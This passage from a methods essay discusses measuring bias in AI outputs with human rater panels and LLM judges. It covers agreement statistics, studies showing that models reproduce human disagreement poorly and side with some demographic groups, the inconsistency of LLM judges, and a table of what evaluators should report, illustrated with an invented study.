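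He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, propose a different test that doesn't use a majority label. They replace each human rater in turn with a language model and check whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. The model passed on a set of film ratings but not on PolitiFact, a set of political statements.

Alpha does not depend on who gave each rating, so a judge could pass this test while always agreeing with one group. Suppose a judge rates exactly as the A raters do in Table 1. Alpha stays at 0.51 if the judge replaces an A rater and rises only to 0.58 if it replaces a B rater. In the second case, however, the judge's ratings break the tie on items 7 to 10, and a majority vote now gives a bias rate of 60 percent.

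### Whether language models reproduce human disagreement

Evaluators would need fewer human raters if language models could imitate a divided panel, but recent studies suggest that models do this poorly, including for stereotypes. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and 23 language models rated 1,580 stereotypical associations on a five-point scale. The average human and model ratings correlated at 0.64, but the models disagreed less with one another than people did and used the highest rating about a third as often. Models from American, European and Chinese companies also shared blind spots about particular social attributes, where their ratings differed from people's, so a panel of models from several companies would still have those blind spots.

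Models can also agree with some groups more than others. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 versions of openly available models with people's ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When not told whose view to take, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, versions trained to follow instructions were on average 0.047 closer to White raters than to Black raters, which is comparable to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step.

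Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group moved its predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A model may also hide disagreement within a group. When told that it was a woman, Llama 70B gave an 84 percent probability to "not offensive at all" for the Reddit comment on which the four women had split. One comment with four raters is weak evidence, but an evaluator who wants to know how Black women rate an output has good reason to ask them.

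Training that improves a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Some had learned to reason from problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. These models predicted the split among human raters better than comparable ordinary models in 62 percent of comparisons on randomly chosen items, where people agreed more, but in only 18 percent on items that closely divided raters.

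Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step helped in 70 percent of comparisons on the divided items. It helped even more to ask a model what percentage of people would apply a label. This nearly always predicted disagreement better than asking it ten times which label people would most likely choose and counting the answers. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 series of early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

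Disagreement between LLM judges isn't necessarily a sign that they reflect human perspectives. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found high disagreement between judges about the same outputs. The judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and a judge's consistency could change with the language and style of the text. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that a judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. An evaluator should therefore run a judge several times before interpreting its disagreement with people.

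### What to report

A reader who sees only a bias rate and an overall alpha can't tell which of these problems affected a study. The next table lists what an evaluator should report, illustrated with an invented study that produced the ratings in Table 1.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of codebook | Raters applied a written standard, published in full, and could select both labels |
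| Composition of the panel | Three raters from A and three from B, how the researchers recruited them, and which affected groups were missing |
| Agreement | Alpha of 0.51 overall and 1.00 within each group |
| Repeat-rating consistency | Each rater labelled all ten outputs again two weeks later and changed no labels |
| Bias rates | 60% in A and 20% in B; both groups object to 20% of outputs, and only A objects to another 40% |
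| Rule for deciding, chosen in advance | Hold the model back if either group's rate is above 10% |

The type of codebook comes first because it affects how to interpret the rest. These raters applied a written standard, so the researchers should check items 7 to 10 for an unclear or misapplied rule before using the rates. If the raters had followed the descriptive instructions of Röttger and colleagues, the same split would itself be a finding.

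The company may not need to resolve the split to make its decision. Both groups' rates are above the 10 percent limit, so the company would hold this model back whichever group is right. With a limit of 30 percent, the model would fail only because of group A's ratings, and the company would have to defend its rule to anyone who shared group B's view.

If an automated judge labelled most of the outputs, the report should also give the judge's consistency over repeated runs and its agreement with each group. A judge that matched the A raters perfectly would agree with the B raters on only six of the ten outputs.
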